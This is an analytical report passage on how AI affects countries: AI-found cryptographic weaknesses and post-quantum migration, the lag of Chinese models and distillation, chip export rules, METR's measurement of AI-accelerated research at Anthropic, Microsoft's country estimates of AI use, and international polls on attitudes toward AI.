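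A country with good mathematicians can use mathematical results from AI models without having the models, but it can't choose which problems the models work on. The Navier–Stokes proof has already caused a dispute over how a problem was chosen. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the advance owed more to earlier human work than the sudden announcement suggests.

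### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The companies had told the US government before making the announcement. American security agencies had raised the alarm earlier in the week (MacDonald, 2026).

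There had been some warning in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could test them before relying on them.

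The move to post-quantum cryptography is slow. The American standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and its draft timetable allowed some older algorithms until 2035. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including in software it bought and devices it can't easily update. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new method before either can drop the old one. Researchers found a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a widely used algorithm, in 2005, but the main web browsers didn't stop trusting websites that relied on it until 2017.

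The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for how early to start replacing encryption algorithms. If an organisation's data must stay secret for x years and replacing the algorithms takes y years, its data is at risk when x + y is more than the number of years until someone can break the current ones. The secrecy period counts because an attacker can store encrypted data now and read it later. A hospital whose records must stay private for 10 years, and which needs 5 years to switch, is safe only if a practical attack is at least 15 years away. Cutting the switch to six months would reduce that to 10.5 years.

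Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. This is the clearest measurable consequence so far, but both are rich software companies that know exactly what the weaknesses are. Other organisations have to act on a warning without details. In this case, a breakthrough in attack makes it more urgent for the defence to spread, and a country whose banks and hospitals replace software slowly will stay exposed for longer, whether or not it builds AI.

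### How long a country keeps its lead

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones in capability by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind the frontier. Anyone can download them, so a country that builds no frontier models can still use slightly older ones.

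A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If American laboratories now make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two, a seven-month lag is equivalent to fourteen months at the old pace. Comparisons between public models also leave out models that laboratories haven't released. But neither American nor Chinese hospitals can use those models, so that part of the lead belongs more to the company that built them than to its country.

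One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same medium-sized model. The model solved 47% of the problems on a hard mathematics test after learning by trial and error, and 73% after learning from the answers of R1, a stronger model. Imitation also cost less. DeepSeek added that going beyond the frontier would probably still require stronger models and more trial and error, so distillation can help developers catch up but is less likely to put them ahead.

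In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). It is uncertain how much distillation has helped them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a reason to emphasise copying, and the developers have a reason to play it down. Distillation is hard to stop without restricting ordinary customers, because a copier's questions can look much like theirs.

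The United States has more control over chips. Chinese laboratories had avoided its export rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent these chips at all.

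If a laboratory releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. If it releases one a year, the average is six months. The doubling Moonshot expects would add about three months to its typical lag, plus any further lag because each new model was weaker than it would have been. That delay is useful to a government that expects the next year to be decisive, but it is small compared with the years most organisations take to change how they work. The rule also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

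### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument that a lead of a few months matters is that AI may now be helping to build its successors. If it is, being ahead could make it easier to stay ahead, as in the research feedback models described earlier. Until recently the evidence was mostly anecdotes from AI companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is the first detailed measurement by outsiders.

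Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast Anthropic's best score rose before and after October 2025.

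| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models to the data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR did not find that AI could do the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

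Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% and have to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but depends on such companies for future access. It is also unknown whether the result applies to messier work.

A doubling of progress would imply a much larger change in how much researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power for training, and METR is confident that computing power did not grow faster than before. Software has to account for the whole acceleration:

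required speed-up in software = 1 + 1 / (software's share of earlier progress)

For overall AI progress to double in speed while its other sources contribute as before, software must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If ideas and tests matter equally, and the supply of tests grows only as before, research labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

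Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption about tests. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will want to buy more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power that trains the final model. He uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

To make software improve 2.5 times as fast, Anthropic would have needed 5.3 times as much labour if its research computing power had stayed on its old trend, but only 3 times as much if that computing power had doubled relative to the trend. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. One could reply that Anthropic had reason to buy the extra chips only because AI gave it more to test. His argument still matters for governments because it implies that limits on chips could slow AI research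 even where AI supplies plenty of labour.

A more basic objection is that the acceleration may have been a one-time event. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and that nobody credited AI agents then. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, in late 2025, and may simply have benefited from the same kind of training. This could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

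The two explanations have different consequences for countries. If a new training method doubled the pace of progress just once, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace, and rivals could catch up by learning the method, as Anthropic perhaps did. If AI keeps raising the pace, doubling it every year, the same three years would bring fourteen years' worth (2 + 4 + 8), and a rival seven months behind would fall further behind in capability each year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A second clear acceleration at Anthropic in 2027, without a new training method or a surge in computing power to explain it, would be strong evidence that AI is the cause.

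## How much AI is used in different countries

Most countries build no frontier models, so they can gain from faster AI research only by using AI. The most widely quoted comparison of AI use across countries is Microsoft's AI user share. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains how the company calculates this share for 147 economies.

### How Microsoft estimates use

Microsoft starts from the diagnostic data that Windows computers send it, which include visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The basic formula is:

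AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

The first term leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. This appears to mean computer use, not AI use, because the stated reason for the cutoff is that infrequent users would lower the estimate.

People can refuse to send diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe most do. Where unusually few agree, Microsoft mixes the national figure with the world average:

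adjusted share = (1 − a) × world average + a × national figure

Here a is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If a is 0.25, the national figure is 50% and the world average is 20%, the adjusted share is 27.5%. This stops a small sample from producing an extreme result, but it also moves countries that really are far ahead or behind closer to the world average.

Microsoft estimates how many people have a computer by counting active Windows devices and scaling the number up to include Macs and other systems. It then converts devices per person into a factor that runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per person to 1 in roughly the top tenth of countries. Microsoft also mentions an adjustment for internet access in its quarterly reports, but its published formula accounts for access only through devices.

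Phones are the weakest part of the estimate, because Microsoft has little direct data on them. It assumes that AI use in each country splits between phones and computers in the same ratio as web traffic, according to data from the analytics company StatCounter. If 40% of a country's computer users use AI and the device factor is 0.75, the computer share is 30%. If phones carry as much traffic as computers, the phone share is also 30%. Microsoft adds the two shares and subtracts 9% (30% × 30%) for people who use AI on both, which gives 51%.

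That subtraction is correct only if the two habits are independent, but people who use a chatbot on a laptop are more likely than others to use one on a phone. If exactly the same people did both, the true share would be 30%, so the estimate in this example could be as much as 21 points too high. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect a slight overestimate.

Microsoft has too little data for separate estimates in 36 of the 147 economies, so it uses regional averages for them. Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda all get the same East African figure.

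### Rankings and trends since early 2025

The table shows the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come mostly from *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an account of Microsoft's report in the Dubai newspaper البيان. Japan's figures for 2025 are calculated from the growth Microsoft reported later.

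| Share using generative AI (%) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
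| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 45.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Germany | 26.5 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Japan | 16.8 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.7 |

Press accounts disagree about AI use in the United Arab Emirates in the second quarter. IT之家 reports 70.1%, which is Microsoft's figure for the first quarter. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, and the Dubai newspaper both report 73.3%.

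Worldwide AI use rose by 1.5 percentage points and then by 1.0, but the first rise covers a longer time because it compares a half-year with a quarter. If each figure describes the middle of its period, the first rise took about four and a half months and the second took three, so AI use grew by about a third of a point a month both times.

South Korea has climbed from 25th to 12th in a year. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, reports that the country had the largest rise of any major economy for three periods in a row. Better Korean-language models and the craze for AI-generated images probably explain much of the early part of that rise. The United States has "finally started to move up", as Microsoft put it, from 24th to 21st. That climb is much less significant, because in the first quarter of 2026 the country was only 0.3 points ahead of Poland in 24th place.

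The gap in AI use between the Global North (roughly the rich countries) and the South has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. In relative terms it has hardly changed, with the North's share going from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. At its recent pace, the South would need three to five years to reach the North's present level, depending on whether its growth follows a logistic curve or a straight line. That delay would matter little in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario and a great deal in their extreme one.

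### Do other measures give the same ranking?

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per person. Israel led with 7.0, followed by Singapore (4.6), Australia (4.1), New Zealand (4.1), South Korea (3.7) and the United States (3.6). India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

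Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Israel are also among Microsoft's top dozen countries for the first half of 2025, and poor countries are far behind in both rankings. But South Korea and the United States rank much higher in Anthropic's index than in Microsoft's ranking at the time, where they were 25th and 23rd. Anthropic measured the volume of use, while Microsoft counted users, so a few programmers who use Claude all day can lift a country's score in Anthropic's index. The United States may therefore have fewer users than its income suggests but heavier ones, or Claude may just sell well there.

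Survey results differ more seriously from Microsoft's estimates for some European countries. In Eurostat's household survey for 2025, 48% of Danes had used generative AI, the highest share in the European Union, compared with 20% of Italians. Microsoft put Denmark at 28.7% and Italy at 27.8% in the second half of that year. If many Danes and Italians refuse to share their data, mixing national figures with the world average would narrow the gap between the two countries in this way, but Microsoft doesn't publish opt-in rates by country. A difference of a few points between two European countries in Microsoft's ranking is therefore weak evidence that one uses AI more.

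*한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (송, 2026) describes a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 workers in August and September 2026. It found that 66.5% of workers in South Korea used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 43% in the United States. Microsoft also ranks South Korea above the United States, but its South Korean figure, which covers everyone and not just workers, was 40.6% a few months earlier. The survey implies a higher share. About 70% of working-age South Koreans have a job, so workers alone would bring the national share to roughly 47%, before adding students or anyone who uses AI only at home.

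The Emirates' 73.3% may instead be too high. Much of the country's workforce consists of migrants in construction, transport and domestic service. If 40% of working-age residents did such jobs and half of them used AI, 89% of everyone else would have to use it to reach that figure. That is possible, since chatbots are useful for translation, but these workers mostly use phones, and Microsoft estimates phone use only by extrapolation. The Emirates very probably uses AI more than most countries do, but its rank is more reliable than the exact figure.

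### The dispute over China

China is the largest gap in the data. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes the country's official internet statistics, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. Six months earlier it had counted 249 million.

CNNIC's count of 515 million users in China cannot be reconciled with Microsoft's figures. Microsoft's averages for the world, the North and the South imply that about four fifths of working-age people, or 4.2 billion, live in the South, so the South must include China. At 13.1%, the South had about 550 million users in the first half of 2025. If 515 million of them were in China, only 1% of working-age people in the rest of the South used AI. That share would still be below 3% if a tenth of CNNIC's users were children or pensioners. Yet Misra and colleagues put Pakistan at 10%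 and Zambia at 12%.

Microsoft's estimates probably undercount AI use in China, for several reasons. Misra and colleagues warn that data from Russia, Iran and part of China are limited, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning beside the same estimates. Many Chinese people also use AI through phone apps, including features inside messaging and search apps, which a record of website visits on Windows would miss. That may also be why Microsoft gave DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, as The Decoder reports. The research firm QuestMobile found that by August 2025 more people used Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, than used DeepSeek's app, so an estimate that leaves 11% for all of DeepSeek's competitors has probably missed a lot of AI use on Chinese phones.

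CNNIC's count, by contrast, is probably too high. It relies on survey answers, covers anyone aged six or over, and can include people who have tried an AI feature only once or twice. Chinese officials also want AI to spread quickly, which gives them some reason to prefer a broad definition of AI use.

The choice between Microsoft's and CNNIC's figures for China affects global estimates as well as China's rank. If Microsoft's figure is near the average for the Global South, replacing it with CNNIC's count, reduced by a tenth to account for children and pensioners, would raise the world's estimated rate of AI use in early 2025 from 15% to about 21%. It would also cut the gap between the Global North and South from 9.8 percentage points to about 2.

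That second result is misleading because it compares a survey in China with computer records everywhere else. American surveys also give much higher figures than Microsoft, with about half of the population using generative AI by late 2025. If we compare only surveys, China was probably somewhat behind the United States in 2025 and catching up fast. Rankings that put China far down the list, and claims that it leads the world in the share of people using AI, either mix the two kinds of measurement or use the less reliable one.

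### What predicts use

Richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by GDP per person and by AI user share and found a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation comes from their formula for AI user share, which multiplies by the number of computers per person, and rich countries have more computers. But the relationship also appears in Anthropic's index, which doesn't use computer counts. In that index, a country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person, which implies that a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more per person.

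Income matters partly because it pays for what people need before they can use AI. Microsoft published these figures with its estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

| Share of people (%) | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Use generative AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

If everyone who uses AI has basic digital skills, 39% of people with those skills in the North use AI, compared with 32% in the South. If the South reached the North's level of skills and 32% of people with those skills still used AI, its AI user share would rise to 22.4%, closing 7 points of the 12-point gap. Access and skills could therefore account for more than half of the gap.

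New internet connections would probably increase AI use less than Misra and colleagues suggest. They calculated that 34% of Zambia's internet users and 33% of Pakistan's used AI, and they read this as evidence of large unmet demand. But people who already have internet access in a poor country tend to be richer, younger and better educated than those who don't. The next Zambians to get online may have less use for a chatbot, or may not find one that works well in their language.

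Income explains much less of the variation among rich countries. In early 2025 most of them had shares between 25% and 45%, with the United States and Denmark below what their incomes would predict. Misra and colleagues thought the levelling-off between 25% and 40% might indicate a ceiling under the conditions of the time. A year later, Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50%, so either conditions had changed or there had been no ceiling.

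Language does not seem to fully explain the differences that remain. Models have worked best in English, which is an official or very common language in Singapore, Ireland, Norway and the Emirates, but France and Spain have stayed ahead of Britain, and the United States trails them all. Poor Japanese can no longer be much of an obstacle either, since GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Yet Japan's share in mid-2026 was still eight points below America's. People may take some years to notice that a tool they once dismissed has improved. Japan's recent growth fits that explanation, as do the gains elsewhere in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 economies where use grew fastest in relative terms between early 2025 and early 2026.

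Formal education does not predict AI use well among rich countries. About two thirds of Japanese people aged 25 to 34 have completed higher education, compared with about a third of Italians of the same age, but Microsoft finds more AI use in Italy. Even if its estimate for Italy is several percentage points too high, education would not explain why Japan is so far behind Singapore or Ireland.

A country's mix of industries affects how much it uses AI, though probably not enough to explain the largest gaps between countries. At the American rates for late 2025 (62% of workers in professional services, 21% in hotels and restaurants), moving 10% of a country's workforce from hotels and restaurants to professional services would raise its overall rate by about four points. That could easily reorder the countries in the middle of Microsoft's list, but it would not close the gap between the United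 States and Singapore.

Misra and colleagues suggest that public sentiment, regulation and the way employers introduce AI may explain some of the remaining differences between countries. Their data can't separate the effects of these factors from one another or from errors in the estimates.

### Building models and using them

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) scores countries separately on frontier models, infrastructure and use. It lists only seven countries with models at or near the frontier: the United States, China, South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel. None of the four countries with the widest use in early 2026 (the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland) was among them. France ranked highest of the seven in use, at 5th, and the United States ranked 21st.

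An AI company can sell the same model in Norway and the United States on the same day at the same price, so Norwegians don't have to wait for a Norwegian laboratory to build one. By contrast, a country without its own manufacturers of electric motors or cars had to import each machine. China is the main exception today, because American companies don't offer their chatbots there and Chinese users depend on domestic models.

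A country can reach the top of the ranking without building a leading model. A home-grown model could still increase use if it handled the local language better or if a government trusted it with confidential records. The data can't show whether this happens, because there are only seven model-building countries and the estimates of use are so uncertain.

### From users to economic gain

The share of people who use AI is 40 percentage points higher in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, but the United States has about ten times as many users because its population is much larger. The share better measures how far a technology has spread through a society, while the number of users matters more to a company deciding where to sell its products.

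Neither number measures the economic gain. Suppose users in both countries do 5% of their work with AI and are 35% more productive when they use it. The Emirates' 40-point lead would then be worth about 0.4% of output by Korinek and colleagues' formula. Americans could close that gap without adding any users if they used AI for 11% of their work instead of 5%. Such a difference in how much of their work users do with AI is quite plausible, given how much heavy and light users differ within one company.

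The AI user share may leave out some of the most valuable use. Misra and colleagues look for visits to AI sites, so an insurance company whose AI agents process claims overnight through a direct connection to a model would probably add no users. Japan's share of users is low for a rich country, but Microsoft found that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. More uploads don't prove that Japan has better software, but they suggest that its programmers are adopting AI faster than its place near the middle of the world ranking would imply.

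## Whether public enthusiasm leads to wider use

Singapore and the United States are both rich, but the share of working-age people who use AI is nearly twice as high in Singapore. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), a French news article on a Gallup survey, reports that 77% of Singaporeans who know about AI think it will help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Misra and colleagues suggested that public sentiment might help explain such gaps in use. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), which describes a survey of 40,000 consumers, says cultural attitudes and trust in institutions play a growing role in adoption.

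Testing this idea requires knowing which publics are enthusiastic, and the main international polls seem to disagree about that.

### What the polls found

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its first large international survey on the subject was *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025). The chapter *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that "equally both" was the most common answer in 15 of 25 countries, and "more excited than concerned" in none.

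Pew's second survey, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), came out in September 2026. Five days later Gallup published *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), the first results of a study with Microsoft that will cover 140 countries. Each survey covered a different set of 37 countries.

Stanford HAI's AI Index takes most of its international figures from a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 84% of Chinese respondents but 38% of Americans said AI products made them excited. Ipsos (2026) repeated the survey and found a similar regional split, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

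| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 countries; 28,333 adults outside the United States, plus Americans | More concerned, more excited or equally both? | Medians: 34% concerned, 42% both, 16% excited |
| Lippert, 2026 | 37 countries; over 50,000 people | The same | Medians: 37% concerned, 41% both |
| Diego-Rosell, 2026 | 37 countries; about 1,000 people in each | Yes or no to each of several feelings about AI | Medians: 72% had a positive feeling, 41% a negative one |
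| Stanford HAI, using Ipsos data for 2025 | 30 countries; 23,216 adults | Agree or disagree with statements about AI products | 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks; 52% were nervous |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 countries | The same | 50% were nervous, according to ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body |

In Pew's 2026 survey, Australians were the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI (53%), followed by Americans and Brazilians (52% each). News reports differ on where excitement was more common than concern. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) lists only Israel, while the Russian news item *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026) also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Even in Israel, only 29% were mainly excited.

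People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about AI in general. In the median country, 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 9% expected more. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain in jobs (27%) than a loss (26%).

Gallup's results look much more positive. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of them, in Russian, in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Chalfant (2026) adds, in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

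### Why Gallup and Pew seem to disagree

Most of the conflict between the Gallup and Pew results could come from their questions. Suppose the same 100 people answer both surveys without changing their views: 20 are only excited about AI, 10 are only worried, 40 are equally curious and worried, and 30 are slightly curious but much more worried. On Gallup's questions, 90 of them have a positive feeling and 80 have a negative one, so optimism is ahead. On Pew's question, 40 are mainly concerned and 20 are mainly excited, so concern is ahead.

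*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Gallup first asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, but many refused to choose. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup therefore asked about each feeling separately, which captures mixed feelings well but does not show which is stronger. The most common positive feeling was curiosity, which people can feel about something they would rather not have in their lives.

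Gallup also asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI tools, who made up 96% of adults in Singapore but only 12% in Malawi. People who have heard of AI are probably better educated, and in about half of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Leaving out those who haven't heard of it could therefore make people in a poor country look more optimistic than they are.

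Online surveys have a similar problem. Stanford HAI warns about it in connection with a 2025 survey of workers by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. Ipsos also recruits people online, so its respondents in China or Indonesia may be keener on technology than the general population. Online recruitment can't explain the difference between Pew and Gallup, because both do most of their international interviews by phone or in person.

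People in some countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. This could inflate the Chinese figures, but none of these surveys measured it. Pollsters could measure this with a list experiment, in which half of the respondents see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus "AI worries me", and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who are worried, without anyone having to admit it.

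Two polls of South Koreans gave very different pictures of how they expect AI to affect jobs. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of South Koreans in a survey by Ipsos and Google expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, yet 76% told Pew they expected fewer jobs. The surveys were about a year apart and worded differently, so public opinion may lie somewhere between the two results.

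The polls agree much more on how countries rank in optimism than on the percentages. Americans, Canadians and Australians are near the pessimistic end in almost all of them, and Singaporeans, Chinese people and Israelis are near the optimistic end in every poll that includes them. It is therefore safer to compare countries' rates of use with their optimism rankings than with percentages from different polls.

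### Do enthusiastic countries use AI more?

Across all 37 countries, AI use appears to be wider where more people worry about it. Gallup found the highest rates of worry in the United States (74%), the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), Britain (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). On average, 29% of people in these seven countries used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

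Income explains much of the paradox, because richer countries use AI more but are also more pessimistic about it. The Economics Observatory, a British research website, compared incomes with results from an earlier Ipsos survey and found that every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The richest countries were the most cautious, except for Singapore. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes another poll, of 18,000 people in 15 countries, that also found more pessimism in advanced economies.

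The Economics Observatory suggests several reasons why people in poorer countries are more enthusiastic about AI. They may see it as a way to make up for missing skills and modernise their industries, while people in richer countries have more to lose. Generative AI also does the kind of office work that is more common in rich countries, and people there have usually heard more about the risks.

The next table sorts some countries by public attitudes toward AI and by how much people use it. It relies on the polls above and on two measures from the previous section, Microsoft's AI user share and Anthropic's index of Claude use per person.

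| | Wide use | Lower use |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful public** | Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Israel | India, Nigeria |
| **Wary public** | Ireland, Norway, Australia, New Zealand | United States (by share of users) |

India and Nigeria are among the most hopeful countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but their use of Claude per person is far below the world average. Enthusiasm alone evidently can't make up for a lack of laptops and internet connections, so poor countries are a bad test of its effect. It is fairer to compare rich countries with each other.

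Among rich countries, those more enthusiastic about AI seem to use it more, but the relationship is weak. The two countries with the widest use, the Emirates and Singapore, have hopeful publics. In Ireland, however, about half of working-age people use AI, although 60% of those who know about it are worried. Norway has about the same rate of use, but the Economics Observatory counts it among the most cautious countries. Australia had the most concerned public in Pew's 2026 survey but was third in Claude use per person.

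Among the six countries that used Claude most per person, the three with more hopeful publics (Israel, Singapore and South Korea) came first, second and fifth, and the three with wary publics came third, fourth and sixth. The more hopeful countries ranked slightly higher, but chance could easily produce that difference. Because the comparison covers only countries with high use, it also omits any country where a lack of enthusiasm kept use low.

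The link between enthusiasm and use is just as mixed within the West. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a clear divide in attitudes, and France uses AI more than Britain or the United States. But English-speaking Ireland uses it slightly more than France and far more than Germany.

The relationship between enthusiasm and use among these countries would nearly disappear without Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Both are small and highly urban, have many people who work in English, and have governments that have promoted AI for years. Any of these factors could explain part of their lead.

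The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG appears to support the claim more strongly. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, and employees were most likely to use AI at work in the countries where they trusted it most. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly. In most of Europe and North America, about half did, and 40% to 48% trusted it.

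But Stanford HAI notes that this ranking is almost the reverse of the one based on whole populations. A likely reason is that the sample consists of employees who answer online surveys. Suppose people like them make up a tenth of a country's working-age population, and 80% of them use AI. If 5% of everyone else uses it, the national rate is 12.5%. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but these adjustments can't make up for the absence of people who never go online.

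Support from employers may also explain the link between trust and use, since good tools and training could raise both. Employees in India, Nigeria, China and the Emirates also reported the most support for AI from their organisations, and Danish workers were far more likely to use chatbots where employers promoted them. South Korea doesn't fit this explanation well. Its employees reported some of the weakest support for AI training, yet two thirds of its workers use generative AI in their jobs.

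### Are users less worried?

Within a country, the people who use AI most tend to worry about it less. Antipov gives Gallup's figures for two of the worried countries.

| Worried about AI (%) | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Canada | 54 | 72 | 69 |

The finding that countries with more daily users are more worried is consistent with daily users being less worried than other people in their own country. Suppose 30% of people in a rich country use AI daily, and 60% of these users and 70% of everyone else are worried. Suppose also that 10% of people in a poor country use it daily, and 30% of these users and 40% of everyone else are worried. Daily users are 10 percentage points less likely to worry in both countries, but 67% of all people in the rich country are worried, compared with 39% in the poor one.

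The Canadian figures also give a rough limit on how much worry could be holding back use. In Gallup's survey, 29% of Canadians used AI daily and 64% of those who knew about it were worried. If nearly all Canadians know about AI, then about 24% of worried Canadians use it daily, compared with 37% of the others. If worry caused that entire difference and every Canadian stopped worrying, daily use would rise from 29% to 37%, a large increase but still well below Singapore's 46%.

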